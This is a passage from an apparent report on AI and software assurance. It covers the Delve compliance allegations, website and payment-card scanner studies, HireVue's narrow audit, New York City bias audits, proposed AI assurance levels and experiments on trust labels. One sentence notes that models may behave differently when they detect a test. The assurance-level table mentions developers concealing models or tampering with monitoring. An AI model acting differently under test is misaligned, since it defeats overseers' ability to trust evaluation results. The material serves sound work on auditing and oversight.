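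Several customers distanced themselves from Delve. The sales-software company 11x planned to change providers, and Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its controls. The app builder Lovable, which also holds an AIUC-1 certificate, said it had already left Delve in late 2025. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory (*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, The Tech, 2026). Kocalar described the removal as "parting ways".

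Scape, another Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve, and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. The distinction is fair, since a company can have good security and a worthless report. But the auditor, not Delve, was supposed to verify the controls. If Scape thought Delve was doing this, other customers may have thought so too.

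Delve was also sued. In March 2026, attackers took over the account that publishes LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI package, and released two versions with malicious code, which were available for about 40 minutes. The AI recruiting company Mercor was among the victims, and hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. LiteLLM's developer had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve and had displayed them to users.

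Two people sued Mercor, Delve and the developer of LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas, on behalf of everyone affected. According to ComplianceHub, their complaint of April 5 alleges that Delve had fabricated compliance reports since about 2023. The filings ComplianceHub describes include no court finding that this is true, and Mercor was not a Delve customer. Even if the plaintiffs prove that the reports were worthless, they may struggle to show that this caused their losses, because an honest auditor might have found weak protection around the publishing account or might have tested other controls and missed it.

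IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. A vendor whose contract with a hospital promised certain controls could be in breach if it didn't have them, even if it believed its SOC 2 report.

### Why reviewers now compare several reports

The AICPA was worried about fast examinations before the public accusations against Delve. It published its article on "fast and easy" reports on February 1, more than six weeks before DeepDelver's post. Its main tool for checking firms' work is peer review, in which accountants from another firm inspect a sample, normally every three years.

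A reviewer who reads one SOC 2 file can easily miss templated work, because the file may look complete and sensible, with a risk assessment, a list of tests and a result for each one. Suppose one in four genuine reports would state that no customer left during the period. Finding that sentence in one report is no reason for suspicion, but the chance that five genuine reports on unrelated companies would all include it is only about one in 1,000.

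In May 2026, the AICPA gave peer reviewers new instructions to ask how a firm uses platforms and whether it finishes examinations unreasonably fast, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs should pick several examinations, often about five, led by different partners. They should then compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes or tests.

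If the firm has not adapted its work to each client, the reviewer will probably call those examinations "nonconforming", meaning they failed to follow professional standards in some important way. The firm may then get a poor peer review report and have to change its quality system or let an outsider check its finished work. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, send them guidance, and help them choose which examinations to inspect. In some cases a specialist also re-checks the reviewer's conclusions, much as engineering colleges re-checked auditors' readings in Gujarat.

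Comparing five reports should be enough to expose a firm that uses the same text for every client, but it is less reliable when the firm does this only for some. A reviewer needs at least two templated reports to see that they match. If half of a firm's reports are templated, five chosen at random will include at least two 81% of the time. If a fifth are templated, the chance is only 26%. A reviewer can improve the odds by choosing reports from the fastest examinations or from those that came through one platform.

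Large buyers could do some of this themselves. A bank with 300 software suppliers may have a dozen reports signed by the same small accounting firm, and could compare them without waiting for a peer review. A startup with ten suppliers probably has too few reports from any one firm to do the same.

The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center" that firms could join, and membership might serve as a badge of quality. The badge would help buyers only if the AICPA excluded some of its own members.

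Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of defective SOC 2 examinations. The AICPA's articles describe warning signs but don't give the share of examinations that reviewers found nonconforming. That share would not describe the whole market anyway, because reviewers deliberately look harder at firms they suspect. A random sample would give a better estimate. If reviewers inspected 200 randomly chosen examinations and found 20 nonconforming, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. Without such a sample, a buyer can't know whether the fast audits that accountants complain about make up 2% of the market or 40%.

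## What an assessment tests and how long the result holds

Even an honest assessor with no stake in the result can issue a badge that gives buyers very little information, because the test may be too shallow to find important faults or the product may change soon afterward. Two groups of researchers measured how shallow some website security tests were by building online shops with known weaknesses and paying companies to find them.

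### Security seals on websites

Some security companies scan online shops for weaknesses and let them display a seal if they pass. Unlike TRUSTe's privacy seal, these seals depend on regular testing, usually by software that repeats the scan every day or week. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten such companies, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year, and found 8,302 websites using their seals.

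The researchers first matched 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed sites of the same type and similar popularity, and looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Sealed sites did better on one sign, with 42% protecting cookies from malicious scripts compared with 30% of unsealed sites. They did worse on two others, including a standard defense against forged requests, which 6% of them used compared with 12% of unsealed sites. The other six signs showed no significant difference. These signs reflect a site's habits and don't prove that anyone could break in, but the results give no reason to think the sealed sites were more careful.

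The researchers then asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to look for weaknesses by hand. Nine agreed. The researchers spent no more than eight hours on each site and found severe weaknesses in seven. In three of the four shops they tested, they could order goods at any price they liked. Nine volunteers are too few to give a reliable rate, and the test had no unsealed group for comparison. However, six of the nine sites had weaknesses that were easy to find but that the seal companies' scans had missed.

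In the last test, Van Goethem and colleagues planted 12 weaknesses in a shop of their own and had eight of the companies scan it. The best company found five of the 11 weaknesses that its service covered. Two companies found none, and four of the 12 weaknesses were missed by all eight.

Suppose that 60% of shops are secure and that each of the others has one serious weakness, equally likely to be any of those 11. The best company would miss the weakness 55% of the time, so its seal would raise a buyer's confidence that a shop is secure from 60% to 73% at most. A seal from a company that found three of the 11 would raise it to 67%, and one from either of the two companies that found nothing would leave it at 60%.

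These misses occurred because the scans covered too little of each site. Only two of the ten companies offered to log in to a customer's site, so most never examined the pages behind the login. A conflict of interest could not easily explain the misses, because software did nearly all the scanning.

### Scans for the payment-card industry

Shops that accept cards online must follow a security standard set by a council of the major card brands. Most show compliance by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly scan by an outside company. The council approves the scanning companies after trying them out on a test site, so the system has a published standard, outside testing and a form of accreditation.

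For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a shop with 35 flaws. Six concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which an outside scan cannot detect. A scan could detect the other 29, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of them before it could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies. After each scan they repaired only what the company required, and they stopped as soon as it certified the shop.

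| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Even Scanner 2, the strictest, certified it with seven serious flaws that the rules required the shop to fix. None detected that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption.

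In other cases a scanner found a flaw and passed the shop anyway. All six scanners reported that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required the shop to fix it. Scanner 1 found 17 flaws and required the shop to fix ten. A buyer would therefore need to know what the test could detect and what a shop had to do to pass.

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology and got the same results for about a sixth of the price.

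Rahaman and colleagues also ran a gentler scan, with 17 checks, on 1,203 real shopping and payment sites and found at least one disqualifying flaw on 86% of them. They assumed that most of these sites had passed an official scan, because banks require it, but could not confirm this. The 86% figure overstates the danger, because the most common disqualifying flaw, a failure to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere were unaltered, was one they rated as medium severity. It affected 63% of sites. They found that 14% of sites sent sensitive information without encryption, which they rated as high severity.

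Real sellers can get certified the same way the researchers did, by fixing the faults the test finds. This improves the product, but after enough rounds almost every seller will pass, and the remaining faults will be ones the test can't detect. An AI vendor that adjusts its agent until it passes a fixed set of hostile prompts has the same incentive to stop once it passes.

### Checking a process, its operation and the product

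Suppose an AI vendor requires staff to try a set of hostile prompts on every new version of its agent before release. An assessor could check this in several ways, each of which can miss something.

| What the assessor checks | How | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The process exists | Reads the rule and finds out who is responsible for it | Staff ignore the rule |
| The process operates | Picks 20 past releases and looks for test records and approvals | Staff run the tests, but the prompts are too easy |
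| The agent behaves well | Tries the assessor's own prompts on the agent | The prompts miss a weakness, or the next version behaves differently |

SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 audits cover how a company's processes operate, but they don't normally include an independent test of the AI.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a governance standard and puts methods for testing an AI system in a separate layer. That layer includes ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how accurately a system classifies things, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, on how well a neural network withstands hostile inputs. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone therefore does not give a buyer the system's error rate.

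The maker of a medical note-taking assistant could identify invented drug allergies as a risk, decide to tolerate them in one in 500 notes, monitor the rate and document everything carefully. That might well satisfy an auditor of its management system. A hospital might consider that rate far too high, but it wouldn't learn the figure from the certificate. It also wouldn't learn whether the assistant makes more mistakes with patients who have strong accents, or whether someone could trick it into opening another patient's record.

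A behavior test covers one version of the agent, while a process check is also useful for judging later versions, because a company that tests carefully is more likely to catch their faults. If an agent changes every month, a buyer may learn more about next year's product from evidence of good testing habits than from last year's score. But good procedures don't guarantee good results, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program showed.

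Behavior tests have limits too. If none of an assessor's attacks succeeded, the buyer needs to know how many were tried. No successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, while none in 3,000 limits it to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the attempts resemble the attacks the agent will face. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which makes test results a less reliable guide to ordinary use.

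### HireVue's narrow audit

An assessment can also examine one part of a product thoroughly and leave out the rest. HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on their recorded interview answers and their performance in games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, an auditing consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* criticized algorithmic decision-making.

ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual employers. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that the work "was not a comprehensive audit". ORCAA also warned that the case it studied was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business.

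HireVue (2021) announced the results in January, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and calling the audited product "a representative use case". The quotation is accurate, but calling the product representative contradicts ORCAA's warning. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring, so the audit covered one use of a feature that most customers had not turned on.

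ORCAA describes its method as "an extended conversation". Its staff interviewed HireVue employees, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then reviewed documents and agreed on a list of improvements. They accepted HireVue's word on which improvements it had made. They also relied on HireVue's assurances about data security, including its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate, because cybersecurity was outside their expertise.

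The audit was still useful. HireVue's software was sending about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed by ethnicity, largely because of very short answers, and HireVue changed how it handled those answers. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case because there is more to learn from one. Choosing a difficult case is a sensible way to find problems, but it makes the result a poor basis for claims about the whole business.

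Alex Engler criticized HireVue's use of the audit in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted. Engler wrote that the audit had "supposedly exonerated" the algorithms, and noted that a company can refuse an auditor access to its data and models. From January 2023, HireVue chose a wider scope and had DCI Consulting Group audit its algorithms for racial and gender bias across several job levels and uses.

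### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The law also covers only race and sex, not age or disability. For these reasons, Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), prefer to call the audits "disparate impact" studies.

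Few employers have published an audit report. Students working on that study spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices to candidates (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated tool under the law, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

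The city's enforcement did little to fill this gap. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from a technology vendor, reports that in a review of 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17.

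The department received only two complaints in those two years, which is weak evidence that candidates were satisfied. Job applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, the comptroller explained in an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department had trouble spotting violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business.

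### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and many of them would be hard for a job applicant or a buyer to use.

Missing data was one reason. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 200 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that under a similarly extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%. They consider the extreme case unlikely, but the audits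 don't contain enough information to rule it out.

Some audits also used data with no clear connection to the employer. The law lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in DCI's audit reports on HireVue tools, which JetBlue, Pfizer and others had posted. Combined records could be an innocent explanation, but readers have no way to check.

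Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function. A test on random scores will tend to show little difference between large groups, however biased the tool is.

Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), trace part of the problem to the city's rules, which specify what auditors must report but mostly let them decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology write that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

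Of the audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Even an incomplete public ratio gives a candidate's lawyer or a journalist a starting point for an investigation. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer's statement that its tool "passed a bias audit" means little.

### Four levels of assurance

Buyers could interpret an assessment more easily if it came with a standard description of how deeply the assessor had looked. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Frontier AI Auditing* for the companies that develop the most advanced models, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI, including AIUC, so they may benefit if companies order more audits. The description is useful partly because it states what each level would miss.

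| Level | Access | Evidence | What it can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its API, plus some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | The assessor's own tests, a review of documents and a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Hidden systems, or differences between written policy and practice |
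| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inside of key systems, test logs, decision records and staff, for months | Repeats of some of the company's own tests, and checks that the tested model is the one in use | Carelessness, and favorable test results chosen selectively | Problems in areas the assessor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, over several years | Continuous monitoring and records of computing use | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
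| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including hardware and unannounced visits | Tamper-evident records and checks by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden systems | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. An AAL-1 assessor would test one system and read the testing policy, but mostly take the company's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the assessor would also repeat some of the company's tests and check the records for a particular release. An AAL-3 assessor would follow releases as they happened, and at AAL-4 several teams would also look for models that the developer had concealed.

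The level describes how confident the assessor can be in a conclusion, even an unfavorable one. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. "Assessed at AAL-3" would therefore be as incomplete a claim as "has a SOC 2 report", because neither states what the assessor concluded.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and more powerful tools. An accurate assessment of the public chatbot alone could therefore mislead readers about the company. Parts that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of actions.

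In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. They were much less certain about the highest levels, but suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon. At the end of 2026, a buyer should probably treat an outside assessment as AAL-1 at best unless the report documents the deeper access that AAL-2 requires.

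They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 assessment $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Even the lowest figure would be too much for most small vendors. But a small vendor's assessor can still state, at almost no cost, which claims it verified and which it took on trust.

### How a result goes out of date

An AI product can change while its name and badge stay the same. Suppose an assessor tests a hospital's note-taking assistant in January, when it can only draft notes from recordings. In March, the vendor lets it add notes directly to patients' records. An error that a doctor would have caught in the draft can now reach the record, so the January result no longer covers the main risk.

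In May the model supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The new model may be better on average but worse with rare drug names, and all the error rates from January are for a model the hospital no longer uses. In June the vendor changes the assistant's standing instructions to ask for shorter notes, and the assistant begins to leave out allergies. That change could be a single sentence, and the vendor might not think of it as a new version.

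Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. Their examples also include changes to safety filters, to the sources a system searches, and to the rules for choosing which model answers a question. A result can be out of date on the day it appears if the assessor tested a trial setup different from the one customers use.

### Annual, quarterly and conditional certificates

The simplest way to deal with change is to put an expiry date on the result. Under Local Law 144, a bias audit lasts one year, and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years, with yearly auditor visits. AIUC-1 requires quarterly technical tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should also lapse, or drop to a lower level, as soon as the product changes in a way that could affect the result.

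Suppose a vendor makes a change of that kind about once every two months, at random times. If an assessor tests the product once a year, the certificate has about a 17% chance of still describing the product on a random day. With quarterly tests, the chance rises to 52%.

A certificate that lapses on every such change would always describe the current product while in force, provided the vendor reported the changes honestly. But if each reassessment took two weeks, the vendor would pay for about five a year and have no certificate for almost a fifth of that time. It might then delay a useful security fix or describe a large change as minor. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new assessment.

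One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. An assessor might review management and security practices once or twice a year and examine a new model when it comes out, while software monitors the live product for changes in behavior. For a small change, the assessor could rerun the tests most likely to be affected. An assessor who monitors the product directly also depends less on the vendor to report changes.

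Frequent testing doesn't make up for a shallow test. The website seals relied on daily or weekly scans, but an annual test that found ten of the 12 planted weaknesses would have been more useful to a shopper than a daily scan that found three. A newly dated report doesn't always contain new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues compared bias audits from 2023 with their 2024 successors and found that some appeared to use data from the same period. The reports also lacked version numbers, so readers couldn't tell whether the tools had changed. The researchers found no successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023.

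Buyers also need to see when a result has lapsed. During the two months that Van Goethem and colleagues monitored the 8,302 sealed sites, 333 seals disappeared or reappeared, and another 189 sites showed a blank space instead of a seal the whole time. Some had probably failed a scan and others may have stopped paying, but in either case a visitor would have seen an ordinary page without a seal. One of the two most popular seal companies kept showing its seal even when it had found weaknesses. A public register that marked a certificate as suspended would be more useful than either approach.

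### What a report must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Together with the problems found in the scans and hiring audits, this suggests that a buyer needs a report to state:

- the exact product and model versions tested, with their settings, tools and data sources, and whether customers use the same setup
- the features, risks and sites that the assessor left out, and why
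- the standard or questions the assessor used, and what counted as a pass
- what the assessor did, including which records it sampled, which tests it ran and where the data came from
- what access the company refused, and which of its statements the assessor accepted without checking
- the results in numbers, such as 14 successful attacks in 2,000 attempts before repairs and two afterward
- who did the work, who paid for it and what other business they have with the company
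- the dates of the tests, the expiry date, the changes that would void the result, and where to check whether it is still valid

A report can cover much of this briefly. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a hiring tool made by Harver, has separate sections on what was in scope, what was out of scope, and the auditor's independence, opinion and methods.

Some details have to stay confidential, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. If HireVue had done this in 2021, ORCAA would have had to decide whether "a representative use case" was a fair description of its audit.

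## How buyers read badges

A clear, complete report doesn't help a buyer who looks only at the badge. Most experiments on AI labels have tested whether a label makes people more willing to use a product. Fewer have tested whether it leads them to better products, and the results could differ, because a badge on every product could raise sales without helping anyone choose.

### Does a label make people more willing to use AI?

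*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest increases, from three experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applicants. Those who saw a certification label scored 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale of intention to use such systems. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised the score by 2.2 points, and a label that also listed seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. People also trusted the system more with the longer label, although the list named goals and gave no test results.

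The first two experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages, and many were students. The third used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found a smaller effect. Intention to use the system averaged 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without it. The label helped a music recommender about as much as a hiring system. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), an earlier survey of 302 people in Switzerland, also found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, but the increase was larger when the stakes were high.

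The label also hurt products that didn't have one. Everyone in the third experiment rated a second system, which had no label. People who could compare it with a labeled system rated their intention to use it at 3.0, while the others rated theirs at 3.3. A good vendor that hasn't yet applied for a certificate could therefore lose customers as its competitors get certified.

These experiments measured what people said they would do. In the earlier example of an automated financial adviser, Tausch and colleagues also asked participants to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group got an automated adviser with no assurance, and another got one certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organization. A third group's adviser came with a mathematical proof that it followed customers' risk preferences, and a fourth group had a human adviser.

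On average, people gave €51,700 to the adviser with no assurance, €54,500 to the certified one and €56,000 to the proven one. These differences could easily be due to chance, but a useful effect is also possible, since the true effect of the proof could plausibly be anywhere from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase. Average trust was slightly lower with the certificate or the proof than with neither, which could also be due to chance. The money was imaginary, so the amounts people gave were only a rough measure of behavior.

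The investment's outcome mattered much more. Participants later learned that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year, and trust was far higher after a gain, even though they had been told that the market was partly responsible. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, reports a similar result from another experiment, with 644 people. Certification raised trust from 3.2 to 3.5 before people used the system, but afterward the system's reliability mattered most. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did.

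### Why the results differ

The researchers told participants very different things about the label. In the third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the labeled system and that the other systems had "not received a certification label". Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV's certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. This warning is true of many certificates, and it may have canceled much of the certificate's effect. If so, some of a badge's influence depends on sellers leaving out such a warning.

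The issuer's reputation matters too. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because TÜV is a familiar name in Germany and its certificate still had little effect there. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that a label may help only when people start with low trust, since it can't add much trust in a system they already consider reliable.

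Research on older labels is also mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kim and others that found no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't know what the labels meant. They also cite a 2016 study in which seals made shoppers trust websites more. A prominent label with a favorable explanation can change people's stated intentions, but the evidence that it changes their behavior is much weaker.

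### Does a label help people choose better products?

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Each participant faced 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned about ten cents for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

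Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, because they had done well on a test that didn't reflect real use. A good system was therefore three times as likely as a bad one to have that label. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were bad.

| | 3 of 10 bad | 6 of 10 bad | 9 of 10 bad |
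|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system with a high-accuracy label is good | 88% | 67% | 25% |
| Reduction in the odds of picking a bad system, when people used AI | 91% | 60% | 55% |
| Extra correct answers per ten decisions | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels did not make people use AI significantly more often, but they helped people choose better systems when they did use it. A seller would want almost the opposite from a badge. The labels helped most in the market with the fewest bad products. In the worst market, three-quarters of the systems with a high-accuracy label were bad, so even a careful buyer would have done better to avoid AI.

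Participants without labels found out after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad barely improved. This fits Edelman's suggestion that buyers were slow to learn what TRUSTe's seal was worth.

Even when another 30 people, all in the worst market, could see exactly which system was good, they let it make only about 58% of their decisions and earned roughly a fifth less than they could have.

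### Do buyers notice how strict a label is?

De Almeida and colleagues did not compare their label with one that was easier to earn. Tausch and colleagues came closer by comparing a mathematical proof with a certificate for a company's processes. The proof is far stronger evidence, but people did not trust the adviser backed by it more. They may not have understood the difference. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people wanted this kind of verification most but understood seals for it least.

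People respond to who issued a label. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 American adults chose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital system, had the same effect, and certification by a local hospital added 8 points. Participants didn't learn what any of the three had checked, so they were judging the names. A local hospital's test on its own patients could be more relevant to participants than FDA approval or Mayo Clinic certification.

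*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) also found that the choice of certifier mattered most. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost none. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the company's management system. So people can make sensible distinctions when someone explains them. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed views on companies certifying themselves, and many liked the idea of a central body.

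A label with lax standards can also make people less careful. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, telling patients that a regulator had approved an AI device raised their odds of intending to use it by 73% and cut their odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%. Relying on the approval in this way is reasonable if it rests on a good test, but risky otherwise.

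If buyers respond to all badges alike, sellers do best with the easiest one to get. Suppose either of two badges brings in $100,000 of extra business, but one requires a strict assessment that costs $60,000 and the other a lax assessment that costs $10,000. As in the earlier example, 80% of good vendors and 10% of bad vendors pass the strict assessment, while 95% of good vendors and 80% of bad vendors pass the lax one.

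A good vendor can expect to make $20,000 from the strict badge and $85,000 from the lax one, so it chooses the lax one, as does a bad vendor. If buyers recognize the strict badge and it brings in $200,000, the good vendor can expect to make $100,000 from it and switches. The bad vendor would lose $40,000 and stays with the lax badge. The strict scheme attracts good vendors only if enough buyers know that it is strict.

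### How a report becomes a checked box

An organization's purchasing process can discourage its staff from reading the evidence. Suppose a hospital group sends 40 vendors a questionnaire with 200 questions, one of which asks whether the vendor has a current SOC 2 report. Each vendor checks "yes" and attaches the report, and the purchasing software gives full marks for that question. A vendor with a clean opinion gets the same score as one whose accountant found serious problems, or whose report leaves out the AI product.

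Reading all 40 reports at three hours each would take one employee three weeks. An employee who skips them runs little personal risk, because the file shows that the hospital requested and received each one. The doctors who know which features matter may never see the reports, and the security staff who see them may not know how doctors will use the product.

According to Biometric Update, Renee Hunter, a Kantara board member and an executive at the identity company Proof, told the Kantara workshop that a trust mark "terminates a particular objection in the sales process". Another speaker said that vendors now sometimes need the mark to get past the request-for-proposals stage. Kantara benefits from that requirement, but Hunter also warned that buyers still need to know what their vendors are doing.

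The label experiments can't show how many organizations open the reports they request, because the participants were deciding for themselves rather than for an organization. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might make better use of technical evidence, but did not test this. A seller with an online trust portal could collect some of the missing data by comparing how many customers request a report with how many open it.

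A buyer can improve the questionnaire with little effort by asking for details that only the report contains. The hospital could ask which products the report covers, when the examination period ended, what opinion the accountant gave and which exceptions appear on which pages, instead of asking whether a report exists. A vendor could still answer falsely, but an employee could check the answers in minutes. The hospital could then read the full reports of its three finalists, which would take nine hours instead of 120.

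### Pass marks, scores and full reports

Suppose an assessor tries the same 1,000 attacks on three AI agents. Four succeed against the first agent, 19 against the second and 21 against the third. The scheme passes any agent with 20 or fewer successful attacks.

| What the buyer gets | What the buyer can do | What the buyer can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Quickly exclude the third agent | See that the first agent did much better than the second |
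| Score | Rank the agents and set its own limit | Tell whether the attacks resemble its own use |
| Full report | Check the version, tools, attacks and repairs | Compare many products quickly |

The pass mark separates the second and third agents, although a gap of two attacks in 1,000 could easily be chance. It doesn't show the gap between the first and second, which is probably real. A grade such as A, B or C would show more, but would have the same problem at each boundary between grades.

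Scores also let buyers with different needs set their own limits. A hospital might reject an agent that fails four times in 1,000, while a company using it to sort newsletters might accept 50 failures. Patients in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* set their own limits too, and one would probably not trust a system that was less than 75% accurate. Others wanted to know what kinds of errors it made, since a missed illness and a false alarm have different consequences but a single score combines them.

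People seem to care more about performance than approval. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, respondents were 33 percentage points more likely to choose AI that outperformed a specialist than AI that did worse than a general practitioner. That was almost three times the effect of FDA approval. A seal that gives no performance figure therefore leaves out what many patients would most like to know.

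A scheme could combine formats by using a pass mark to exclude clearly unsafe products, printing the main results beside it, and linking to the full report for buyers who need to check whether the test fits their use.

### Reading one claim

Know Center, a European center for AI and data science, offers a seal called "Trustworthy AI – by Know Center". Suppose a hospital sees it on the website of a vendor that sells a note-taking assistant.

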